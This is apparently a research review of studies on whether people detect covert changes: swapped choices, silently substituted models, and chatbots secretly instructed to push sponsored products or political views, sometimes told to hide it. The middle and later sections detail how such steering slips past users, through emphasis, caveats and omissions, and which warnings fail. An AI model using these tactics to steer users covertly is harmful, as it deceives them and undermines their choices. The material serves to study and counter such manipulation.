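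Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the Swedish experiment before a presidential election in Argentina. Participants detected 40% of 131 altered answers in face-to-face interviews and 45% of 4,848 online. The online figure is less certain because the researchers counted any wish to change an altered answer as a detection, and some people may have changed their minds. The experiment did not reproduce the Swedish finding that altered answers could shift voting intentions. In the interviews, nobody who had named a candidate switched to the other one, and online the group given altered answers switched barely more often than the control group.

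### Swapped AI responses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a choice blindness experiment with AI-written text. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of chatbot responses and chose the better one in each pair. Companies commonly collect training data this way. On four trials per person, the next page showed only the rejected response, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice, and asked them to justify choosing it.

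Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant had chosen a sensible answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, this person praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

The 9% is probably a low estimate of how many swaps people noticed. Wu had two language models classify the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the displayed response was not the one they had chosen. Criticising the displayed response did not count. Some justifications that didn't mention a swap fitted the original response better than the displayed one. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described them in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected to any at the time.

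Many of the choices may also have been close to arbitrary. Participants agreed with the preferences already recorded in the dataset only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Someone who barely preferred one response has little reason to object when the other appears. The experiment is still the closest of the choice blindness studies to ordinary chatbot use, though participants had read the response they chose only moments before, an advantage users rarely have.

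### People who notice and say nothing

A participant who keeps quiet may have noticed the swap and decided not to mention it. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed that the effect was real and that participants had not simply been afraid to speak up. But people who have just defended the wrong photograph may not want to admit that they noticed the swap.

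Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this more directly. They asked 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer, swapped eight of 30 choices, and tracked the size of participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. The researchers then revealed the trick, gave them a sheet with all 30 pairs, and asked which ones had involved a swap. Participants marked 84% of the swapped pairs and only 3% of the others, for an average d′ of 2.7. They also recognised 83% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, and their pupils had widened at those swaps too.

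Participants had ordinary reasons for not reporting swaps. Thirteen people reported some swaps and explained why they hadn't reported others, and 11 of them said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Another ten never reported a swap, and nine of them had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

This is good evidence that many apparently blind participants had noticed the swaps, but it doesn't settle the matter for every experiment. Someone looking at the sheet could have worked out afterwards that a pair must have involved a swap. An earlier team had also found wider pupils at unreported swaps, but thought this reflected mental effort without awareness. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with black-and-white faces, participants reported 60% of the swaps but recognised only 29% of those they had not reported. The memory test was not very sensitive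 here, because participants also failed to recognise nearly half of the swaps they had reported aloud. Some of the silent participants had probably noticed a swap and forgotten it, and others probably never noticed.

Later questioning raises detection rates by very different amounts in different experiments. In Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach's *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), for example, people took part in a mock eyewitness procedure and then saw identifications they had not made. They detected 19% of these at the time, but more than twice as many when questioned later.

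| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Changes reported at the time | Further changes reported only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 13% |
| Sagana and colleagues | Eyewitness identifications | 19% | 42% |
| Hall and colleagues | Answers on moral principles | 34% | 11% |
| Hall and colleagues | Answers on current issues | 49% | 1% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56% | 36% |
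| Grassi and colleagues | Faces | 60% | 12% |

The concurrent rates in the last two rows are high partly because each participant went through eight swaps, and so had eight chances to grow suspicious. Reports became more frequent as the experiment went on. Only 24% of participants reported the first swap of a colour photograph at the time, although 76% picked it out afterwards. The first swap is the better comparison for a provider that alters an answer once.

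Whether people speak up also depends on how much they trust whoever is in charge. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025), 77 students chose between faces on a computer. For two of the three groups, a staged computer crash interrupted the task, and an actor playing a researcher either fixed it confidently or admitted to lacking the skills for this kind of error. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked a button to say they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those whose computer had not crashed. By the last swap, the difference was no longer significant.

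In a second experiment, the actor posed as another participant and praised or criticized the laboratory in the waiting room. Students who heard it was unreliable reported 12 of 60 swaps, compared with 5 of 63 for the others, but they also raised false alarms on 2.9% of the unaltered trials, compared with 0.4%. These figures give a d′ of about 1.1 for the distrustful students and 1.2 for the trusting ones. The distrustful students were no better at telling swaps from unaltered trials; they reported more swaps because they needed less evidence to report one. In the first experiment, false alarms hardly differed between the groups, so the crash may also have made people look more closely. A third experiment, with 442 people online, found a smaller effect that again disappeared after the first swap.

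If the same is true of AI products, people who trust a provider will report fewer of the changes that they half notice. Wu argues that noticing a change without reporting it makes no difference to training data, because the company records the same wrong preference either way. It does make a difference to users, who can check or ignore an answer they distrust without telling the provider or other users. Complaint counts therefore understate how many people noticed something, and experiments that probe people's memory overstate how many would have reported it.

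People who speak up about a changed answer often blame themselves. Participants who caught the reversed answers on Hall and colleagues' clipboard typically said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. None of Rieznik and colleagues' interviewees suspected a trick. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, a study that altered eyewitness answers, participants corrected 61% of 161 alterations, but only eight of the 54 suspected that anyone had manipulated their answers.

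### Size, expectation and personal importance

None of these participants had much to lose by missing a change. The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you* raises this objection to the calculator study, suggesting that people might check more thoroughly when filling in a tax form. LaCour and colleagues had tried a modest incentive in a third study, offering 122 students a chance of a $5 gift card if they scored well. These students did better on the mathematics than those in the earlier studies but were no more suspicious of the calculator. Grassi and colleagues told about half of the people judging colour photographs that correct choices would improve their chances of winning a €50 voucher, and this made no clear difference either. The prizes were too small to show what people would do with a tax form, but the results suggest that wanting to do well is not enough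 to make people notice changes.

Evidence is mixed on whether people notice swaps more often when a choice matters to them. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) found that when a choice was relevant to them, adolescents noticed 11% of swaps as they happened, compared with 10% when it was not. But people with extreme opinions were better at noticing reversed survey answers, and Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. Participants in Grassi and colleagues' own experiments were also more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice.

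The difference may arise because people with a firm opinion or a favourite chocolate know exactly what they should be getting, whereas a prize only gives people a reason to care. In the moral survey, people who felt strongly about a particular statement were better at noticing its reversal, but those who said they held strong moral opinions overall were not.

The size of a change seems to work in a similar way. Students became suspicious of answers that had been more than doubled mainly when the result contradicted something they knew about the world, and multiplying a whole set of figures by ten could produce no such contradiction. Warning people that something may be wrong does not give them the missing knowledge. In Sagana and colleagues' experiment, telling people that errors might occur made some of them quicker to detect the false identifications but did not increase the number they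 detected.

Whether people notice a change they are not looking for therefore depends mostly on whether they already have a definite idea of what the answer should be. A larger change is easier to notice if it takes the answer outside what they expect, and personal importance helps if it has made their expectations firm. Chatbot users often have no definite expectation, because they tend to ask about things they do not know. Someone who asks for a summary of a report they have not read probably will not notice that the main finding is missing, however much they care about getting it right, whereas someone who wrote the report probably will.

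## A face-search model swapped without notice

In the calculator and choice blindness experiments, researchers altered particular answers. When a provider swaps a model, the source of every answer changes, and many of the new answers may be as good as the old ones or better. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested directly whether people notice such a swap. They chose a task with known right answers, identifying people in photographs from the American Civil War.

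### Eight searches with two models

Civil War Photo Sleuth is a website for identifying unknown people in old portraits. A user submits a portrait, and a face recognition model lists the most similar faces in a database of more than 50,000 photographs. The user then compares these faces with the portrait and decides whether any of them belongs to the same person.

Mohanty and colleagues built a copy of the results page and recruited 252 people online. Each person made eight searches, and for each one the software chose at random between two models from Microsoft's Azure service, one from 2017 and one from 2021. Participants compared at least three candidates with the portrait and rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100. After every search but the first, they also said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous search. This gave seven judgments per person, or 1,764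 in total.

Participants did not know when the model changed, but they knew from the question that it might. They were therefore deliberately looking for a change, and they had more help than most users get. The comparison screen showed both portraits, how long the model had taken each time, how many results it had found, and the participant's own accuracy ratings.

On the 20 portraits in the experiment, the new model had an average precision of 0.79, compared with 0.41 for the old one. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct matches come near the top of the list. The new model listed about 20 results per search, and the old one about 378. For one portrait, the old model returned 849 faces, with the five correct matches at positions 23, 87, 149, 179 and 791. The new model returned 32, with correct matches in the first three places and two more in the top 20.

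### Reporting changes that had not happened

Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.87% of comparisons. They were right 56.98% of the time when it had changed and 38.38% of the time when it had not.

Taken alone, the 56.98% suggests that people notice a model change more often than not. But participants also reported a change in 61.62% of the comparisons where the model had stayed the same. The hit rate is therefore 57% and the false-alarm rate 62%, and d′, which is zero for someone who can't tell changed cases from unchanged ones, is slightly negative:

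d′ = z(56.98%) − z(61.62%) ≈ 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12

Participants said "different" about 59% of the time overall, and they said it no more often when the model had changed. Their d′ was −0.12, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. A value well below zero would mean that something was systematically misleading them. The percentages imply that the model had changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so someone who answered "different" every time would have done better than the participants did.

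### The cues people used and the ones they ignored

The number of results on the screen was a good clue to which model had run the search. According to the counts that Mohanty and colleagues published, the old model returned more than 35 results for 15 of the 20 portraits, while the new one did so for only one. A participant who assumed that any list of more than 35 results came from the old model would have caught about 73% of the changes, with a false-alarm rate of about 25%, for a d′ of about 1.3. That rule is easier to find with all 40 counts in hand than after a few searches, but even a rough version would have beaten guessing.

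Response time was an even better clue for some participants. Mohanty and colleagues divided people into four groups. In two of the groups, they always added a 12-second delay to the same model, while the other model took three to five seconds. Anyone in those groups who paid attention to the delay could have got every comparison right.

Neither clue significantly affected people's answers, but the difference between their accuracy ratings for the two searches did. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. In one place a larger difference makes people less likely to detect a switch, and in another it makes them more likely to call the models different. The second version makes more sense, because someone who rated one search far above the other has a reason to suspect a different model.

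These ratings were a poor guide because they depended on the portrait as well as the model. Each time a participant judged that a candidate was the person in the portrait, the model's rating rose by about 24 points. But neither model found a correct match for four of the 20 portraits, while both ranked one first for several others. The model would have seemed to get much worse when a participant went from an easy portrait to an impossible one, which probably explains many of the false alarms. Chatbot users can make the same mistake when they ask a simple question one day and a hard one the next.

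Participants' comments show that they drew conclusions from whatever the results happened to contain. One participant saw the same two matches in different searches and took this as a sign that the AI was the same. Another decided that a model was new because it seemed to take ethnic features into account, although the model had not changed.

### What the swap did to people's work

Participants did respond to the better model without knowing they were using it. They gave it an average rating of 33.6, compared with 18.3 for the old one. That difference is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is easy to detect in an average over 2,016 searches but very hard for one person to detect by comparing two. With the new model, people also spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through about 12 fewer results. Merely believing that the model had changed had almost no effect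 on their behavior, except that they scrolled through two more results.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches that the model listed | 54% | 76% |
| Listed matches that participants identified | 56% | 63% |
| Participants' identifications that were correct | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong identifications when the list had no correct match | 25% | 28% |

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the new model made little difference to people's performance. Of the three measures of participants' own work, only the share of listed matches that they identified improved significantly. But that measure leaves out matches that the model never listed, and the old model missed far more of them. Multiplying the first two rows gives a rough estimate that people using the new model would find over 50% more of the correct matches. If a provider switched back to the old model, users would lose about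 a third of their correct identifications. They would see no sign of most of that loss, because the model would never show them those faces.

### Ten regular users and their theories

In April 2023, Civil War Photo Sleuth added the new model to its live website and let users switch between the two. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users to investigate ten photographs each over two weeks, try both models, and keep a diary. Because the users knew which model was which, this part of the study could show what experienced people think of a change they know about, but not whether they would notice a hidden one.

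Seven of the ten preferred the new model overall. When judging individual photographs, they chose the new model 54 times, the old one 27 times, and both 19 times. Some found it exhausting to look through hundreds of results, while others liked the longer lists because they might contain an unexpected match.

The users' explanations of how the models worked contradicted each other. One user thought the new model focused on facial hair, another on the eyes and nose, and a third on hairstyle. Two thought the old model gave too much weight to hats. One decided the new model could read words written on the photographs. Two said the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. One of these users said it felt slower because it produced so many more results.

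*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a similar mistake about how chatbots had changed. Users had called OpenAI's GPT-4o more empathetic, but a comparison of three generations of GPT models found no difference in measured empathy. The models did differ in how well they recognised a user in crisis and how safe their advice was.

### Why the result may not carry over to chatbots

Changes were harder to notice in the face-search experiment because participants saw a new portrait in almost every search. Each person ran eight searches with seven portraits, so only one portrait appeared twice, once with each model. In most searches, participants had to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the portrait. Chatbot users have the same problem because they rarely ask the same question twice, but those who repeat a task every week would have a better chance of noticing a change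 than these participants did.

The model also changed about every other search, so people had no time to learn how either one normally behaved. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has a much firmer idea of what to expect. Participants did not improve over the seven comparisons, but seven is too few to show what long experience would do. They were also paid online workers, not historians or collectors. The regular users in the diary study might have done better in a blind test, although their conflicting theories give some reason to doubt it.

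A model swap may be easier to notice in text than in face search because language models have recognisable habits. A new model may write longer answers, use more bullet points or stop using emojis, and a user can see these changes without knowing whether the answer is correct. But the face-search screen displayed a number that usually showed which model was in use, and chatbots seldom offer such a simple clue.

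Changes were also easier to notice because the researchers asked about them after every search and both sets of details were on the screen at once. The d′ of −0.12 is therefore good evidence that people can fail to recognise a large difference in quality even when they are looking for it. It is weaker evidence about a change in style.

### Blind tests of language models

Recent blind tests of language models mostly asked people which model they preferred, not whether the model had changed. These preferences are still some evidence of whether people can tell a strong model from a weak one.

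Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closest to a secret downgrade. In December 2025, AI agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. The company ran the market four times, and in two of the runs each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Employees then ranked their results from all four runs without knowing which model had produced each one.

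Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce. Employees also rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly balanced. With only 28 people, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell the runs apart, and someone might reasonably prefer a run because of what they got in it, such as a better snowboard. Still, the weaker model's disadvantage was not obvious to these employees, who worked at an AI company and were looking at real results.

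Volf and Frederiksen (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence*, found something similar in conversation. Nineteen people talked for two minutes each to three animated robot faces, which ran small, medium and large versions of the same model. The largest had more than seven times as many weights as the smallest, but participants did not rate it as significantly more intelligent or natural. Frequent AI users seemed more sensitive to the difference, though this was an exploratory result from a very small group. The robots also had instructions to keep most replies under two sentences, which left little room for the larger model's abilities to show.

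People do notice differences in style when they can see two answers together. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, had 490 people compare the two models in 850 conversations without knowing which was which. Preferences were close, with GPT-4o preferred in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, but people consistently described GPT-4o as more casual and flattering and GPT-5 as more professional. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o* describes a public blind test of the same two models. Its anonymous developer told both models to give short, unformatted answers because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which".

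These results fit the face-search experiment fairly well. People have trouble judging which model is better from a few outputs, but they can often see that two models write differently. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that people distinguished human answers from GPT-5's with a d′ of 0.77 in one version of the task and 0.27 in another. Two language models may well be harder to tell apart than a person and a language model.

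A label can also hide a swap. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models and a page introducing it, often under the name of a better or worse model, so someone using GPT-3.5 might think it was GPT-5. Before starting, people shown an overly flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those shown an overly modest one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The model people actually used affected the quality of their work but did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. The study measured impressions rather than suspicion, so some participants may have doubted the label. Still, a provider that substitutes a cheaper model under the same name benefits from the original's reputation.

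Users who rely on memory face a different problem, because their standards change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They included only models that had not changed. For 14 pairs of models that came up often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad, a judgement made against a remembered standard, rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and harder prompts did not explain the trend. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

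## Advertising and political slant inserted into chatbot answers

Without swapping the model, a provider can add one hidden instruction that makes a chatbot favour a sponsor's products or one side of a political argument. The answers can stay fluent and mostly accurate. Since 2023, several research groups have given a model such an instruction, let people use it, and asked them afterwards whether they noticed anything. These experiments are the closest tests of whether users notice covert changes to text answers. Most also measured whether the altered answers changed what people chose or believed.

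### Advertisements in answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked brand names into its answers wherever they were relevant. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality, and asked them to do tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group saw no advertisements, a second saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw ones with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Products came up about eight times in the average conversation.

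In the groups that received advertisements, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer thought of them as advertising. One said that the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". Another thought a mention of Marvel in a story they had requested was relevant, not an attempt to sell anything. Some participants with more experience of chatbots recognised the advertising immediately. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than without them.

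These participants saw the added words but often did not recognize why they were there. Tang and colleagues did not measure whether the advertisements changed what people bought. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured both what people noticed and what they chose. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles, and participants expected to receive their pick. The software randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

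Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and 22% of them chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 27% chose one. That rose to 61% when the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to pick sponsored books, and was 41% when it also had instructions to hide this.

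Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, towards which books. Only 22% of those with the persuasive chatbot reported steering, and 15% of those with the concealing one. Those who did were mostly right about which books it favoured. On average, 80% of the books they named in the first group were sponsored, and 68% in the second.

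Every group in the experiment saw some promotion, so the false-alarm rate can't be measured directly. The closest substitute is the rate at which users of the chatbot that described every book neutrally reported steering, which the published figures imply was about 10%. Using that rate, d′ was about 0.5 for the persuasive chatbot and 0.25 for the concealing one. Both values may be somewhat higher, because the neutral chatbot still listed sponsored books first, which is a mild form of steering.

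### Slanted suggestions and political advice

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds of them had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the model behind it, GPT-3, argue for one side. Eighty-six percent of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended view.

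Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote without help. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. To measure whether participants noticed the slant, the researchers asked them if the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% disagreed when the slant matched their own opinion, and 30% when it contradicted their opinion. The question may have missed some people who noticed the slant, since a person can find one-sided suggestions reasonable.

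The difference between 10% and 30% fits the experiments with calculators and swapped choices, in which people mostly noticed changes that contradicted something they already knew or believed. A slant that agrees with users' opinions is therefore the least likely to attract complaints. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two more experiments of this kind with 2,582 people (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024). Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias.

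Users were much better at detecting bias in an experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants used it to learn about obscure political topics and to divide a city's leftover funds among four services. Of those given a slanted model, 54% later said it was likely or definitely biased.

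Several things could explain the higher rate. The slanted models were blunt, taking a position on nearly every item of a political test, whereas the neutral model declined to answer 76% of the items. All the participants identified with a party, which may have made them more alert to the other side's arguments. The researchers also asked directly whether the model was biased, which makes a yes more likely. In this analysis, they did not count how often participants wrongly called the neutral model biased, so the 54% hit rate cannot be compared with a false-alarm rate.

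The slanted models changed people's decisions even when the slant contradicted their politics. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the money by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all of these experiments, people used an unfamiliar tool for a few minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters their own chatbot platform and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second model checked these remarks and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced. The remarks were far subtler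 than those in the real case of Grok, which in May 2025 brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

At the end, participants rated on five-point scales whether the platform was trying to persuade them and whether it felt biased. On average, participants with the slanted chatbot gave ratings 0.13 and 0.12 standard deviations higher than participants with the unmodified one did. An individual user could therefore hardly tell which chatbot they had.

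The gap was small partly because 40% of the people with the slanted chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. The hidden instructions raised the share who saw at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If only those people changed their ratings, the gap among them would be about 0.25 standard deviations, which is still small. People readily recognised open, sustained persuasion. Some participants had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued with them about basic income throughout, and they rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than others rated a chat on a neutral topic.

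Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and secretly by changing only a chatbot's instructions, because arguing more often or more forcefully would reveal the attempt.

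The book experiment suggests that this depends on the subject. Salvi and colleagues' concealing chatbot roughly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and about six in seven of its users reported nothing. All of those conversations were about choosing a book, whereas basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations with the slanted chatbot. Few people have a settled opinion on a novel they have never heard of. The political remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

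The voters with the slanted chatbot trusted it as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages, but they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A provider would therefore see little change in its usage figures during those weeks, and perhaps a slow loss of users later. Ordinary users might react even less, because these participants knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive content.

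### Why a slant is harder to find than a wrong number

A slanted chatbot answer may contain no false statement for a user to check. In Salvi and colleagues' transcripts, the persuasive chatbot rarely invented facts about a book. It wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one and attached more caveats to the unsponsored ones. These caveats, along with flat descriptions of the unsponsored books, best predicted whether people chose a sponsored book. Praise for sponsored books did not predict this choice, but its effect is hard to measure because the chatbot praised nearly all of them.

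A chatbot could show bias toward a sponsored novel by warning that an unsponsored one is 700 pages long and starts slowly, while leaving out that the sponsored novel is just as long. The warning may be true and useful, and a reader can notice the omission only by knowing both books or comparing many descriptions.

Political slant works in a similar way. Fisher and colleagues found that their liberal, conservative and neutral models used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different considerations. The conservative model stressed public safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed education and a fairer society, all legitimate concerns for a city. Emphasis alone can also change opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search pages on publicly debated issues, and their attitudes moved towards the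 side the AI summary stressed, whether benefits or harms.

A writer can check every suggestion carefully, reject the bad ones, and still end up with a one-sided text. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already selected the ideas they saw.

Even people who are looking for manipulation disagree about where it is. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot instructed to steer people towards a harmful goal, such as risky investments for someone who asked about managing money. Two of the researchers independently marked the manipulative tactics in 100 of its replies. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between their labels and a language model's was only 0.01 to 0.11. People who tried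 an early version of the chatbot, however, often recognised its purpose unaided, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

### Noticing without resisting

There is little evidence that people who notice a slant discount it. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between participants who recognised the bias and those who did not. The comparison is weak, because only about 100 people recognised the bias and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant noticed its slant more often and accepted fewer suggestions, but their disagreement could explain both.

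In Smith and colleagues' main experiment, an interface pointed out the manipulation to 238 of the participants as they chatted. Even so, only 4.6% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, while about six times as many disputed what it said. People moved less towards the chatbot's goal if they disputed its arguments more often, although this does not prove that arguing back protected them. There was no reliable link between how often people challenged its motives and how little they moved.

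Learning that a chatbot had steered them also changed few people's decisions about books. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their chosen book, and roughly a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. Among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points. Keeping it may have been sensible, since a book can be a good choice even if a chatbot pushed it.

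Knowing about AI may protect people a little from slanted answers. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on conservative topics. The effect was borderline or absent elsewhere in the experiment. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the result may partly reflect confidence or general scepticism.

### Labels and warnings

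Experiments that randomly assign a label or warning give better evidence than comparisons between people who happened to notice and those who didn't. One group in the book experiment received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" beside those products. They were better at identifying the promoted books, but most still chose a promoted book.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure among 1,500 British participants who talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. Another saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to conceal its aim. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a simpler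 approach with 3,208 Americans. They warned some participants before the conversation that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Smith and colleagues' interface gave the most specific warnings. It named the type of pressure in each manipulative reply and, on request, highlighted the words that applied it.

| Experiment | Information given to users | Influence without it | Influence with it |
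|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Warning and "Sponsored" labels | 61% chose a sponsored book | 56% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | "AI-generated" label | 12.6-point shift in opinion | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 12.6-point shift in opinion | 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | General warning about persuasion | 8.4-point shift in opinion | About half as much |
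| Smith and colleagues | Flags on manipulative replies | 15.3-point shift in belief | 3.3 points |

The "AI-generated" label failed even though 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. Nearly everyone in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Memory for labels was also unreliable, since 30% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered one.

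The "Sponsored" labels may have had some effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points in the share of people choosing a sponsored book. Even a reduction that large would remove less than a third of the chatbot's influence (the increase over the 20% expected by chance), while the political warnings removed about half.

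The difference may be because participants in the political experiments had recorded their opinion before the conversation and could go back to it, while book buyers had made no earlier choice. Buyers who distrusted the sponsored book still had to choose among alternatives that the chatbot had undersold.

Other warnings have had little or no effect on AI's influence. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of slanted writing suggestions, told Scientific American that the team had warned people before or after they wrote and that "nothing helped". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people using an AI that told them what they wanted to hear. Labels that described this tendency slightly reduced trust in the system but had little effect on how far people followed it, and a basic AI label changed neither. Smith and colleagues'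 flags also reduced people's trust in the chatbot more than their intention to act on its advice.

The most effective disclosures depend on the provider's cooperation. Smith and colleagues could flag replies accurately because their chatbot recorded which tactic it was about to use, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show the instructions because they had written them. A provider that is hiding a slant will disclose neither. Anyone can give the general warning without the provider's help, and Orchinik and Rand found that adding which way the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

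A general warning may also make people resist accurate answers. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it 28% less effective at correcting people's mistaken beliefs. In signal detection terms, a warning may lower the threshold for suspicion without raising d′, the ability to distinguish a slanted chatbot from a fair one. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's overall trust in AI after a warning, which is some evidence against this. But they warned only people whose chatbot was trying to persuade them, so they could not test whether the warning raises d′.

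Users can also reduce a commercial slant without detecting it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models instructed to recommend sponsored products. When the user added a request for a table, in roughly two dozen words, the preference for sponsored products disappeared in every model. A table probably helps because it gives each product the same columns, which makes it harder to undersell the alternatives. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception, a problem that educating users does not solve.

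## An estimate of how often users would notice

To catch a provider altering an answer, a user has to check the answer, find the fault, and work out that the provider caused it. The experiments so far mostly measured the second step, because the researchers either told people to look or asked them afterwards what they had seen. An estimate for ordinary users also has to account for the first and third steps.

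### Three conditional probabilities

Consider only people who have received an altered answer. Let C mean that someone checks it, F that they find the fault, and A that they attribute the fault to a change by the provider. The chance of all three is

P(C and F and A) = P(C) × P(F | C) × P(A | C and F)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(F | C) is the share of checkers who find the fault. It can differ a lot from the share of all users who could find it.

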